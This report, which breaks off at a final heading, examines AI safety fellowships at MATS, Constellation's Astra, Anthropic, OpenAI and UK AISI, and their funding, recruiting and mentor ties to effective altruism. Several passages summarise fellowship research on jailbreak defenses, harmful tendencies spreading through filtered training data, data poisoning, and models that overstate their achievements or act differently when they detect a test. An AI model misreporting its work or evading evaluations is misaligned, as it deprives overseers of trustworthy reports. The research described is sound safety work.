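# AI safety fellowships run by companies, governments and universities, and their ties to effective altruist programs

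## The programs compared and what a separate lineage would mean

An AI safety fellowship is a paid, fixed-term research placement under a mentor, open to people who do not yet work in the field. AI safety is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The early fellowships came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and treats catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. Since early 2025, companies that build frontier AI models have also run fellowships, and government institutes and university centers bring in newcomers too. It is unclear whether these routes reach different people, because they may rely on the same selection network, meaning the connected people who choose mentors, give references and rank applicants.

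### What a fellowship offers

MATS, the largest fellowship to come out of the EA movement, offers fairly typical terms. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the January 2027 cohort will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London, for $1,600 a week. MATS also pays for travel, housing, office space and weekday meals. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and a MATS research manager helps plan the work and restart it when it stalls. Fellows submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. Those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can stay another 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted about 80% of the fellows who asked to stay.

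Most MATS mentors work for other organizations. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research among their employers. These mentors also have a large say in admission. Applicants apply first to a broad track, such as policy or systems security, and then to streams within it. Each stream is the project area of one mentor or team. The mentor or team ranks the applicants, the applicants rank the streams, and a matching process gives each successful applicant one offer. At some stages, MATS also sends referees a questionnaire. MATS doesn't require earlier experience in AI safety, but applicants whose referees the mentors already know may still have an advantage.

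Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS, has argued in online comments that an AI safety researcher takes years to train and often needs an apprenticeship, which few people can provide. He estimated that the whole field had 2,000 to 4,000 full-time positions. Without a program like MATS, he wrote, a junior researcher's realistic option is to apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers an email. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants at the time, and he said that many of those it rejected were already proficient researchers or engineers. He noted that people rejected by Harvard or Google can try other colleges and companies, but AI safety may be too small to offer similar alternatives.

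Kidd has an interest in the case for programs like his. Still, the organizers had designed MATS around the same diagnosis early on. In their April 2022 call, the SERI team (the Stanford group that then ran MATS) wrote that many capable people lacked the contacts to find a mentor, peers to discuss research with, financial stability, or a willingness to take risks. They treated mentor time as the main constraint and preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. One reader objected that the design might put off the cautious people it was meant to help, since applicants secured a research place only after a month of training and a two-week trial with a mentor.

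Many fellows stay in the field. Constellation says over 80% of the first cohort of its Astra Fellowship now work full-time in AI safety, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of this is due to the program and how much to the quality of the people it picked.

### Effective altruism and the origins of MATS and Astra

The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) described effective altruism as a philosophy of doing good based on evidence rather than intuition or tradition, with an emphasis on steering college students toward high-impact careers. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, then president of Stanford's EA student group, told the newspaper that many effective altruists want the future to go well and so care about preventing human extinction. A movement that advises students on careers and worries about extinction has good reason to build training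 programs. It also had a large funder in Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Here, an EA-founded program is one started by people from the movement or with its money, whatever the program calls itself now.

MATS began at Stanford under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which had roots in both the university and the effective altruism (EA) community. In spring 2019, the epidemiologist Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, a professor who directed a program on science, technology and society, started a course on human extinction. It drew more interest than they expected, and by Luby's account, someone from the EA community and Open Philanthropy then each contacted him. Stanford launched SERI as an alliance of three university units and the local EA community on 15 May 2020, the date given in the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Open Philanthropy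 paid for SERI's first student summer projects. By June 2022 it had given SERI more than $1.5 million, and Effective Altruism Funds had given $60,000.

In late 2021 SERI tried out a program called ML Alignment Theory Scholars, or MATS. (The letters now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.) The researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. According to SERI's account that December, the organizers asked the mentors of a reading course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, to name promising participants, whom they then interviewed. The chosen scholars spent ten hours a week for six weeks working through Hubinger's reading list and rewriting a piece of existing research more clearly and fully. Some then went on to two months of original work, based on his assessment of what they had written.

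The reading course came from EA Cambridge, so the first applicants reached MATS through the movement's own teaching. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, provided the early money. It made three grants totaling $195,000 for the collaboration, paid to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helped with the finances, and then gave about $1.0 million for the second cohort. SERI said its ideal applicant for that cohort would understand the field as well as someone who had completed the Cambridge course. Six mentors took part, and SERI listed more than fifteen for the following winter. Kidd, who became co-executive director in 2022, had organized an EA group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021.

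MATS has since grown into an independent nonprofit with three cohorts a year. Its 2026 call invites applications from people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, including specialists in national security and biosecurity. The call reaches well beyond a single reading course, but outsiders can't tell from it what share of accepted fellows come from the newer groups.

The Astra Fellowship instead grew out of a shared office. Constellation, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs it, was once a project of Redwood Research. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* records a $3 million grant in June 2023 for office space used by people from roughly 20 organizations, including some Open Philanthropy staff. That October, Constellation invited applications for about 20 places in a program running from January to April 2024. One commenter, replying to a question under the call, counted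 four mentors who also taught in MATS. Open Philanthropy made two further grants, totaling $16.75 million, for Constellation's activities, including fellowships.

Constellation now belongs to an independent nonprofit, the Constellation Institute. Astra lasts five months and pays a stipend of $8,400 a month. The 2023 call described Constellation as a research center for the safe development of transformative AI and did not mention effective altruism, although it appeared on the movement's main forum. This report counts Astra as EA-founded because of its funding and early surroundings. *Astra Fellowship*, the entry on the movement's opportunities board, carries the tag "Direct/increased engagement with EA", which suggests that the board's editors also see a connection.

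### The newer programs

**Companies.** A lab fellowship is run or funded by a company that builds frontier AI models. Anthropic began its program with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, the first of whom started in March 2025, and now reports more than 200 fellows. USC Viterbi (2026) told its engineering students that the company offered five tracks by September 2026, including one in economics and policy. OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot in April, whose first cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

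The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives grants to outside researchers, and its staff mentor fellows in programs run by nonprofits. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) recruits through federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements, among other means, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. None of these is strictly a fellowship, but all can bring newcomers into AI safety work.

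**Universities.** The computer scientist Stuart Russell leads UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which dates from 2016. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory has a fellowship program that appears among Open Philanthropy's grants for 2025.

### Five layers of lineage

A program's lineage consists of who founded it, who funds it, who administers it, who mentors its fellows, and where its applicants come from. The table shows what one would expect for each of these five in two pure cases. Most real programs will fall between them.

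| Layer | If the program were independent | If it extended the older network |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Staff of the company, agency or university, with no background in EA groups or programs | Former organizers or fellows of EA-founded programs |
| Money | The host's own budget, public funds or general science funders | Coefficient Giving or another EA-aligned funder |
| Administration | The host's own staff recruit, interview and house the fellows | A nonprofit from the older network does so, or the host's organizers came from one |
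| Mentors | Mostly people who never taught or studied in MATS or Astra | Many of the same names, or graduates of those programs |
| Applicants | Mostly newcomers from universities and industry, with referees from outside the network | Many with an EA course or an earlier fellowship behind them, and referees from inside it |

Funding is weak evidence of whether an AI company's fellowship has a separate lineage, because a wealthy company would pay for it out of its own budget either way. It is stronger evidence for a university center, which has to find outside funds.

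Shared mentors are harder to interpret. If the field has only a few thousand full-time workers, and only some are senior enough to supervise, even a program with no ties to MATS would have some of the same mentors. A count of shared mentors therefore means little without an estimate of what share of all qualified mentors have already taught in the older programs. Also, when an Anthropic employee mentors in both MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, MATS may have drawn on the company's staff rather than the reverse.

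Administration is probably the most informative layer for the company programs. A large employer has its own recruiters and could run the process itself, so handing it to a nonprofit from the older network is a choice, though not necessarily an ideological one. The nonprofit may simply have the office space and the experience.

The EA opportunities board lists OpenAI's program as *Safety Fellowship*, so effective altruists will hear of it, but this is weak evidence of a shared applicant pool because anyone can copy a public notice. Stated admission preferences are stronger evidence. In its 2026 call for Astra, Constellation asked mid-career applicants for meaningful earlier exposure to AI safety and gave two other fellowships, ERA and Pivotal, as examples of where to get it. If the lab programs favor the same experience, people will move from one fellowship to the next, and counting the programs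 will overstate the number of separate routes into the field.

Different organizations can supply a program's money, mentors and administration, so calling one of these programs simply "EA" or "independent" leaves out most of what is known about it. Anthropic provides the money and mentors for its fellowship, while Constellation manages the applications and interviews. The arrangement is nearly the opposite at Berkeley, where a professor leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI inside a public university and Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to launch it. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* lists civil servants from UK AISI as mentors for a nine-week program in London that the institute does not run. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* names UK AISI among the partners that submitted projects for its fellows the summer before.

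None of the five layers shows what a fellow believes. At least one Constellation staff member built up MATS's London program before joining, and so brought over contacts and a way of running things. Those can affect who hears of a program and whose recommendation counts, but they do not determine the convictions of a physicist who applied because the research looked interesting and the stipend covered the rent. Astra asks for motivation to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but people come to that concern in many ways. Edwards, who co-led an initiative that EA money supported, came to study extinction after 30 years of work on climate change and earlier research on computers in nuclear war. To learn whether fellows hold EA views, someone would have to ask them or find their own statements.

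### The evidence and its main gap

Four kinds of evidence bear on the question. Program documents are the most reliable source on who pays, who handles applications and what the organizers say they want, though the people they accept may not match that description. Published mentor lists can be used to count shared names, but the problem of small numbers described earlier applies. Career records, such as biographies and professional profiles, can show that a person was in an earlier fellowship or an EA group, but only if that person chose to mention it. Applicant and selection data would come closest to answering the question, because researchers could compare the people who applied with the people who got in, but programs seldom release these data.

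The largest gap is in information about the backgrounds of accepted fellows at the companies and in government. Anthropic says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, but does not say how many had held earlier fellowships or been in EA groups. OpenAI published its announcement before choosing any fellows. The notices from US CAISI and UK AISI cover how to join and who is eligible, but not the backgrounds of people who have joined. Names may appear on team pages or in the author lines of papers, but a researcher would have to compile them person by person.

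Lab programs could disclose more about their fellows. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the AI policy nonprofit IAPS, gives biographies of its current cohort, and one of them mentions a recently completed MATS fellowship. If every lab fellow had a published biography like that, anyone could count how many had already been through an EA-founded program.

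## Company fellowships and who does their recruiting

The companies' instructions to applicants show that Constellation handles much of their recruiting. In the first half of 2026, Constellation managed applications and interviews for every part of Anthropic's fellowship. OpenAI offers its fellows workspace at Constellation and directs applicants' questions to a Constellation address. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, Anthropic appears to have taken over recruiting for three of its five project areas, while Constellation probably still handles safety and security.

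### Growth of the Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic completed about a dozen projects with outside researchers in the year before it announced its pilot fellowship in 2024. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that many talented researchers and engineers were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. The company aimed the program at mid-career technical people, though people at any career stage could apply. Fellows would work full-time with Anthropic mentors for six months without becoming employees, and the company wanted each to finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

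Anthropic also wrote that it was just as interested in newcomers with exceptional technical ability and a real commitment to safe AI as in people with exposure to safety research. The early organizers of MATS, by contrast, had looked for people who already knew the field. But Anthropic's statement is evidence only of what the company intended. If most of the strongest applicants had already been through MATS, they could have filled the pilot without anyone at the company planning it.

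The format of Anthropic's fellowship changed several times. When Anthropic advertised for a program lead in 2025, the fellowship ran twice a year for about two months, and fellows who did well could stay for four more. By March 2026, Anthropic was offering everyone four months. It had closed applications for a May cohort, was accepting them for July, and planned another cohort for late September. The program had also expanded beyond safety research. In May, Anthropic listed five broad project areas, which it called "workstreams": AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), and economics and societal impacts.

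Anthropic says that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows so far have published work from their fellowship. In one earlier cohort, over 80% produced papers. The overall figure may be lower partly because the most recent fellows have had less time to publish.

One Anthropic fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls the method a key component of the safeguards under which it released its more capable models. A group of fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a model with a fondness for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model also became fond of owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the fellows had rigorously filtered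 the data.

In its 2025 advertisement, Anthropic wrote that most of its Alignment Science team's recent papers and new hires had come from the fellowship and similar programs. The company did not name the similar programs or give separate figures, so the fellowship's own share is unclear. Still, the people who choose fellows have some influence over who later joins one of the field's main research teams.

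The company pays well by the standards of the field. In 2026 it offered fellows $3,850 a week, about twice Astra's stipend, plus around $15,000 a month for computing. Together, the stipend and computing come to roughly $127,000 per fellow over four months. A mid-career engineer with a family might accept those terms but turn down a fellowship that paid half as much.

The Anthropic program is less open to international researchers than Astra, the EA-founded program in Berkeley. Anthropic's fellows must already have permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because the company doesn't sponsor visas for them. Constellation offered visa support to international applicants for Astra's January 2026 cohort.

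### From application to mentor

Anthropic advertised the fellowship on its own job board, but in the first half of 2026 a notice below the form on that page directed applicants to use a separate form from Constellation instead. Anthropic called Constellation its "official hiring partner". Constellation also emailed applicants about their progress. An entry on the EA opportunities board, *AI Security Fellow*, linked directly to Constellation's form, so some people could apply without seeing Anthropic's page.

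In March, applicants had to choose between the safety and security programs. By May, Anthropic asked applicants for their preferences but considered everyone for all five workstreams by default. Applicants had to be fluent in Python and available full time.

Anthropic listed the initial application and reference check together as the first stage, followed by technical assessments and interviews, and then a research discussion. Some workstreams added their own tests. It is unclear from the postings how much weight references carried or who held the research discussion.

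An early reference check can favor insiders even if nobody intends it to. Suppose two applicants have equally good code, but one has a letter from a well-known safety researcher and the other has a letter from a manager at a bank. A reviewer who knows the researcher can interpret the first letter more easily. Blind technical tests would reduce this advantage, but only for applicants who get far enough to take them.

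After Anthropic admits fellows, it matches them with mentors. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and develop the project with their mentor. In MATS, mentors rank applicants before anyone receives an offer. This difference suggests that Anthropic's general screening matters more than MATS's, because applicants must pass it before they are matched with a mentor. An individual mentor at Anthropic may have less power to bring in a particular person, although mentors could still take part in the interviews.

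Anthropic also requires applicants to use its official form rather than apply through a mentor, though they may read the mentor's earlier work. This rule appears in WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a job board's copy of a posting for January 2027. The rule prevents people from applying by email to someone they know, but not from naming that person as a referee.

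### Separate routes for safety and capabilities

People in AI safety often distinguish their work from "capabilities" research, which makes AI models better at what they do. The two overlap, but the distinction matters to many of them because a more capable model may also be more dangerous. Anthropic's expansion brought both into one fellowship. For the reinforcement learning workstream, Anthropic proposed projects to improve its Claude models in the fellow's area of expertise and projects on safety-related tasks.

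In May and June 2026, Constellation managed applications and interviews for all applicants to Anthropic's fellowships. It also ran the Berkeley workspace and provided program support to safety and security fellows, while Anthropic directly supported fellows on capabilities projects. Anthropic wrote that it was working to separate capabilities applications from safety and security applications in future rounds.

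Anthropic seems to have stopped recruiting fellows through Constellation. In June, it sent applicants for reinforcement learning to Constellation's portal and explained Constellation's role in some detail. WFH.team's copy of the posting for January 2027, which covers both reinforcement learning and machine learning systems, omits that explanation and has applicants apply on the page itself. The designated workspace is now in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Anthropic made the same changes for economics and policy, where it now pays $4,615 a week. Both texts come from copies on job boards, and the absence of Constellation's name is weaker evidence than an announcement. But the application link, workspace and interview process all changed at once, so a simple omission is unlikely.

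There is no sign of a similar change for safety and security. Anthropic is accepting applications for the January cohort until 18 October and has not said in its announcement who will process them. USC Viterbi listed safety and security among the tracks open for that cohort. Constellation's staff page still lists the Anthropic program among those its team supports, so Constellation probably still recruits for these two workstreams.

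| Workstream | Recruiting in May and June 2026 | Support for fellows in May and June 2026 | Recruiting for January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Constellation | Constellation | Probably Constellation |
| AI security | Constellation | Constellation | Probably Constellation |
| Reinforcement learning | Constellation | Anthropic for capabilities projects | Anthropic, apparently |
| Machine learning systems | Constellation | Anthropic for capabilities projects | Anthropic, apparently |
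| Economics and policy | Constellation | Not stated | Anthropic, apparently |

The split in recruiting may follow Constellation's mission, with Constellation taking applications in safety and security and Anthropic taking the rest. A split between safety and capabilities wouldn't explain why Anthropic now seems to take economics applications itself, since a study of AI's effect on wages wouldn't make Claude more capable.

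Anthropic hasn't given its reasons. Constellation may have found it awkward to recruit people for capabilities work, since it exists to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The shared portal made this worse because Anthropic considered every applicant for every workstream by default, so someone who came to Constellation hoping to work on safety could have been offered capabilities work. The reasons may also have been practical. The program had grown, Anthropic has plenty of recruiters, and its engineers may have wanted their fellows nearby.

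If Anthropic now recruits fellows directly for three workstreams, it could presumably do the same for the two safety workstreams that Constellation handles. This weakens one innocent explanation for Constellation's role, that Anthropic had no recruiting process of its own. Keeping Constellation for safety would then be a deliberate choice, though the reason could still be Constellation's office or experience rather than its contacts.

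The handling of references also changed. For January, Anthropic describes an initial application, assessments and interviews for the workstreams it recruits for itself, and says it may ask for references later. If the process works that way in practice, newcomers to these workstreams can demonstrate their abilities before anyone contacts their references. It is unclear whether the safety and security applications still begin with a reference check.

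### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its fellowship on 6 April 2026 and accepted applications until 3 May. The first cohort lasts nearly five months. OpenAI offered a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from its own staff, and asked each fellow to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The program's priorities included robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley, where they share Constellation's space with other fellows.

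OpenAI wrote that "we" would review all submissions and notify successful applicants by 25 July, which most naturally means that OpenAI would choose them. But the address for questions about the process is at constellation.org, so Constellation at least deals with applicants. It may also screen them. Anthropic states plainly that Constellation manages its applications and interviews, but OpenAI's announcement has no similar statement. OpenAI required reference contacts and said it cared more about research ability, technical judgment and execution than about credentials. It doesn't seem to have published the names of the fellows it chose.

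The connection is clearer after fellows are selected. Peter Wallich, who co-leads Constellation's research programs team, says in his staff-page biography that the team supports the Astra, Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships. One team in one building therefore helps run all three, though they have different sponsors and the two companies supply their own mentors. Constellation closed 2026 applications for Astra on 3 May, the same day OpenAI closed applications for its fellowship. That could be a coincidence or a convenience for staff handling both.

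The announcement drew criticism for its timing. OpenAI posted it on social media hours after The New Yorker published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Farrow himself pointed out the timing. He and Marantz reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and another team that studied readiness for such systems. They also reported that OpenAI no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings.

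OpenAI had not publicly responded to the magazine's specific claims when The Next Web wrote about them, and it didn't address them in the fellowship announcement. The timing alone proves little. OpenAI must have planned the program before that morning, because it had to arrange the workspace, the application form and the Constellation address. But it could have chosen when to announce the program, since the reporters had asked to speak with its safety researchers and the company would have known that an article was coming.

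The Next Web's other, more substantial objection was that the fellowship directs outsiders toward safety questions at arm's length without restoring the company's internal teams. OpenAI's terms partly support this reading. Fellows receive credits to use its models through the same interface as outside developers, but have no access to its internal systems. They can study how a released model behaves, but would have difficulty with a project that depends on unreleased models or internal training data. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with public tools and open models. However, the two companies differ in how much safety research their own employees do, and an outside fellowship can't make up for a shortage of internal research.

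People also carry contacts from one company to another. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team until he left the company in May 2024, and by March 2026 Anthropic was listing him as a potential mentor for its own fellows.

OpenAI had supported outside researchers before. In late 2023 it offered $10 million in grants for superalignment research, including one-year fellowships for graduate students. It has also run a residency that trains people from other fields for jobs at the company. More recently, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by UK AISI, with the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helping to administer the grant. Since OpenAI has used outside help to administer other safety funding, its arrangement with Constellation needn't reflect special loyalty to the EA network.

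### Companies that lend mentors

A company can also take part in fellowships without running one. Google DeepMind researchers, for example, mentor in MATS, and Constellation has named DeepMind among the employers of Astra's mentors. A company that lends mentors contributes little beyond their time, because the nonprofit finds the applicants, pays the fellows and provides the office. A DeepMind researcher who mentors in MATS can choose a junior collaborator without DeepMind having to recruit one.

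This arrangement gives a company much less control over the applicant pool. The nonprofit decides where to advertise and whom to screen out before a mentor sees the applications. If it reaches mostly people who already know the safety field, even an open-minded mentor will choose mostly from them.

Google, Microsoft and Meta also take research interns and student researchers through their ordinary hiring, and some of them may work on safety. These placements usually serve industrial research in general rather than aiming to bring people into AI safety, so they fall outside the definition of a safety fellowship used here. They could still be one of the more independent routes into the field, since a doctoral student who spends a summer testing a model's robustness at one of these companies might never have heard of MATS. Finding out would require records of individual interns and their projects,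 because a company's internship page doesn't separate safety work from the rest. The companies may also run smaller safety programs that attract less notice.

### Constellation's origins and staff

Constellation itself came mostly out of the older network. According to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, Thomas co-founded Redwood, Constellation's former parent, led it for two years and then became chief executive of Constellation. Open Philanthropy gave Constellation $3.2 million for general support in addition to its grants for the office and for programs, for a recorded total of almost $23 million.

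These grants make it harder to tell who funds the lab fellowships. The companies sponsor them, but it isn't clear what they pay Constellation for its work. If the fees are less than the cost, philanthropic money from the EA movement is helping two very wealthy companies find researchers. If the fees meet or exceed the cost, the companies are helping to sustain an organization that the movement's main funder built up. Constellation could settle this by publishing its income from each program.

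Constellation's staff have more varied backgrounds than its funding would suggest. Nicole Ross, the interim chief executive, previously worked at Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organization in the movement. Of the eight people Constellation lists under research programs, two have biographies that mention MATS or Astra. Aris Richardson worked on programs at MATS. Henry Sleight built up MATS's London program, worked closely with its mentors at Anthropic, and was an Astra fellow under Ethan Perez, who is also a potential mentor in Anthropic's fellowship. A third, Morgan Simpson, held a summer fellowship at the Stanford initiative that started MATS and later managed research at the ERA and Pivotal fellowships.

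The other five include a former Tesla chief of staff, a former physician in training and a nuclear risk specialist. The team's two leaders came from software startups and the UK government. Short biographies leave things out, but the team does not appear to be made up entirely of MATS alumni.

These biographies are also limited as evidence about recruitment, because most of the people in that group manage research and support fellows after they arrive. Constellation assigns applications to a separate talent mobilization team, and its staff page has only one biography of someone who might be on that team, a person who works with the founders of new organizations. The people who read applications could have quite different backgrounds from the people who support the fellows.

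In its job advertisement *Talent Mobilization Lead*, Constellation sought someone to find talent through networks, programs and referrals, notice promising people before others did, advise them on their careers and introduce them to employers. Constellation's *Talent Mobilization Program Manager* describes a more junior job running fellowship application cycles and coordinating with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that grew out of EA, and BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety. Constellation listed familiarity with the AI safety, EA or research communities as a bonus.

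A good recruiter in any small field would do much the same, but referrals tend to reach people whom someone in the network already knows. Constellation also helps people get into fellowships and later helps them find jobs. Its office hosts more than 200 people a week from dozens of safety organizations, so its staff hear about openings and candidates that an outsider wouldn't. This helps newcomers who get in, but it could hurt those its reviewers turn down, particularly if they apply to several programs that Constellation helps to run. It isn't known whether its staff share notes on applicants between programs.

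### Who decides on an applicant

"Managed by Constellation" could describe several arrangements, and applicants would see much the same emails under each. Constellation might collect the forms, schedule interviews and leave every decision to Anthropic. It might choose a shortlist and let Anthropic's researchers make the final selection. Or it might make the offers itself, using criteria Anthropic supplied.

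The available evidence makes the first arrangement unlikely. *Talent Fellows / Contractors*, a notice on the EA opportunities board, describes work for Constellation reviewing more than 10,000 applications through résumé screening, code reviews, technical interviews and reference calls. These reviewers would be judging applicants, not just processing their paperwork. The notice doesn't name the Anthropic fellowship, though it mentions working closely with teams at Anthropic and at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is also an AI-generated summary, so some details may be inaccurate.

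If the figure is right, most applications must get a quick first look. At ten minutes each, 10,000 applications would take about 1,670 hours. The notice listed a preference for at least 20 hours a week in February and March. At that rate, reading every application once would take about ten reviewers, not counting interviews or calls.

Anthropic kept some control over recruiting for its fellowship. In 2025 it advertised for a program lead to coordinate the review and selection of applicants, manage contractors, collect project proposals and match fellows with mentors. The salary was between $210,000 and $435,000 a year, so Anthropic presumably expected more than clerical supervision. The duties may have changed since Constellation became the official recruiting partner, but the advertisement makes it unlikely that Anthropic left the choice of fellows entirely to a nonprofit.

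It therefore seems most likely that Constellation shortlists the safety and security applicants and Anthropic chooses among them, though no published document confirms this. Constellation's reviewers would still have a great deal of influence. If 10,000 people applied, the reviewers sent 500 to Anthropic, and Anthropic accepted 50, then Anthropic would have chosen every fellow, but the reviewers would have made more than 95% of the rejections. Anthropic would not know if the reviewers had rejected talented people with unusual backgrounds.

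Constellation would have less influence if Anthropic wrote a strict scoring guide, checked a sample of the rejections or let its own researchers add names to the shortlist. The researchers might add people from outside Constellation's network or more people from inside it, depending on whom they know. Anthropic could show much of how the selection works, without naming applicants, by publishing the scoring guide and the number of people rejected at each stage.

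## Government institutes and how they bring in new researchers

Neither UK AISI nor US CAISI appears to run an AI safety fellowship of its own. Anyone who wants a few paid months under a UK government mentor therefore has to go through a nonprofit, of which MATS is the best documented.

| Route | Where it exists | Who pays the researcher | How open it is to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream in MATS | UK AISI | MATS | Open at any career stage, but applicants need machine learning experience |
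| Staff job | UK AISI and US CAISI | The government | UK AISI advertises some junior posts |
| Secondment (a loan from the usual employer) or guest research | UK AISI and US CAISI | Often the home employer | Mostly suits people who already have a post elsewhere |
| Research grant | UK AISI and its partners | The researcher's institution, out of the grant | Mostly as a junior member of a funded team |
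| Policy placement | US federal offices, with none confirmed at US CAISI | In some cases a nonprofit | Open to people new to government, but the work is policy rather than research |

### UK AISI's two streams in MATS

UK AISI's red team attacks AI models and their safeguards to find weaknesses before someone dangerous does. Staff from the team mentor two London-based streams in MATS, the larger of which has six mentors. According to MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*, fellows in the larger stream work on misuse by bad actors, alignment (making a model behave as intended) or control (keeping a model under human control even if it is misaligned). A fellow might build software that attacks safeguards automatically, or study data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data.

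Alexandra Souly and Robert Kirk, two of the six, also mentor a separate stream on models' tendencies toward dangerous behavior. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* lists three sample projects. One would measure how often a model overstates its achievements on a long, hard task, by comparing what it did with its final report. The mentor who proposed it expects more capable models to misreport less on any given task, because they can do the task properly, but thinks the problem may persist on tasks at the edge of their ability. Such misreporting could be disastrous if people come to rely on these models for safety research.

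Another project would automate the search for situations in which a model misbehaves, for instance by repeatedly altering a prompt and keeping the versions that come closest to producing bad behavior. The last project concerns models that can tell when someone is testing them and change their behavior as a result. A fellow would compare ways to detect this, including questioning the model, reading its written reasoning and inspecting its internal activity, since a model might recognize a test and behave differently without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

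All this is close to the team's regular work, which includes testing AI companies' models before release. However, the notices don't guarantee fellows access to unreleased models.

Mentors in both streams look for hands-on experience with large language models and strong technical foundations, ideally including PyTorch (a standard machine learning library) or Inspect (UK AISI's software for testing models). They want people who can argue for their own research ideas but will put team efforts ahead of solo work, and who have a "mission-driven mindset" and curiosity about how research can affect policy. For the alignment stream, they also list earlier work on alignment evaluations or red-teaming. Neither stream's criteria include a doctorate or any connection to effective altruism. Still, someone who has already done a safety project, perhaps in another fellowship, would meet the alignment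 stream's criteria much more easily than a good programmer who hasn't.

Fellows choose from projects the team has defined in advance. They can also propose their own, but the team may not take them up. Souly and Kirk offer one to two hours of individual meetings a week.

Neither notice specifies who selects the fellows. If the streams follow MATS's usual procedure, in which mentors rank applicants, government researchers probably have the most influence over who is chosen, but MATS advertises for and screens the applicants first. Unlike Google DeepMind, which also lends mentors to MATS, UK AISI is part of a government department, and departments normally have to fill their own jobs by open competition. MATS fellows are not civil servants, so those rules presumably don't apply to them.

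The arrangement benefits the institute because MATS pays the stipends and the red team gets months of help from people it can later encourage to apply for jobs. Some mentors took similar routes. Asa Cooper Stickland was a MATS fellow, and Giorgi Giglemiani did research at LASR Labs, another London program. Kirk's and Eric Winsor's biographies mention no fellowship.

### Jobs at UK AISI

Most people who join the AI Security Institute as staff go through open recruitment. According to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical jobs submit a CV and a short written statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. The institute mentions secondments and consulting contracts, but no residency or fellowship.

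Some of these jobs are junior. The AI Security Institute advertised for a research assistant, with a deadline in June 2026, on a team that studies human influence. This is probably the closest the institute has to an entry-level research route that doesn't depend on an outside program. Unlike fellowships, which take applications on a schedule, government jobs appear when a team has a vacancy, and the institute's careers page currently lists no open technical posts.

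One job advertisement from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, gives direct evidence that a MATS fellowship helps applicants. The Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI models can still be trusted, listed earlier training in AI safety, "such as through the MATS program or similar," as one of four useful signs in a research scientist. The others included knowledge of the alignment literature and experience with particular research methods, and the team said it didn't expect candidates to have all four. The list for research engineers has no similar item. The EA movement's *Opportunities Board* also carried the job, though AISI may not have posted it there itself.

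In September, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* used different criteria. It looked for peer-reviewed publications at leading machine learning venues and didn't mention fellowships, although the team was open to junior hires. A recent doctoral graduate with two good conference papers and no contacts in AI safety would have looked strong by these criteria.

But Winsor and Xander Davies lead that team, and both mentor in the MATS stream. After three months with them, a fellow has learned what they value, and they have seen how the fellow works. Published criteria can't remove that advantage, which summer interns have in most industries, but the hiring process limits it. Candidates can expect technical tests, conversations with technical and non-technical staff from across the institute, and a final interview with senior leaders, so the team leads can't just hire their favorite fellow.

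UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and will sponsor their visas, which Anthropic's fellowship doesn't do. However, in both advertisements the institute strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which it says usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. It expected to pay £85,000 to £95,000 for the Model Transparency job.

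UK AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has hosted a fellowship on another subject. Under the *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) from The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, researchers and engineers were to spend 12 months in the department building tools for government, such as AI assistants that can handle sensitive documents securely. UK AISI could presumably make a similar arrangement for safety research with a university or the Turing Institute instead of relying on MATS. MATS may just be the easiest option, since it already has the applicants, the stipends and a London office.

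### The Alignment Project

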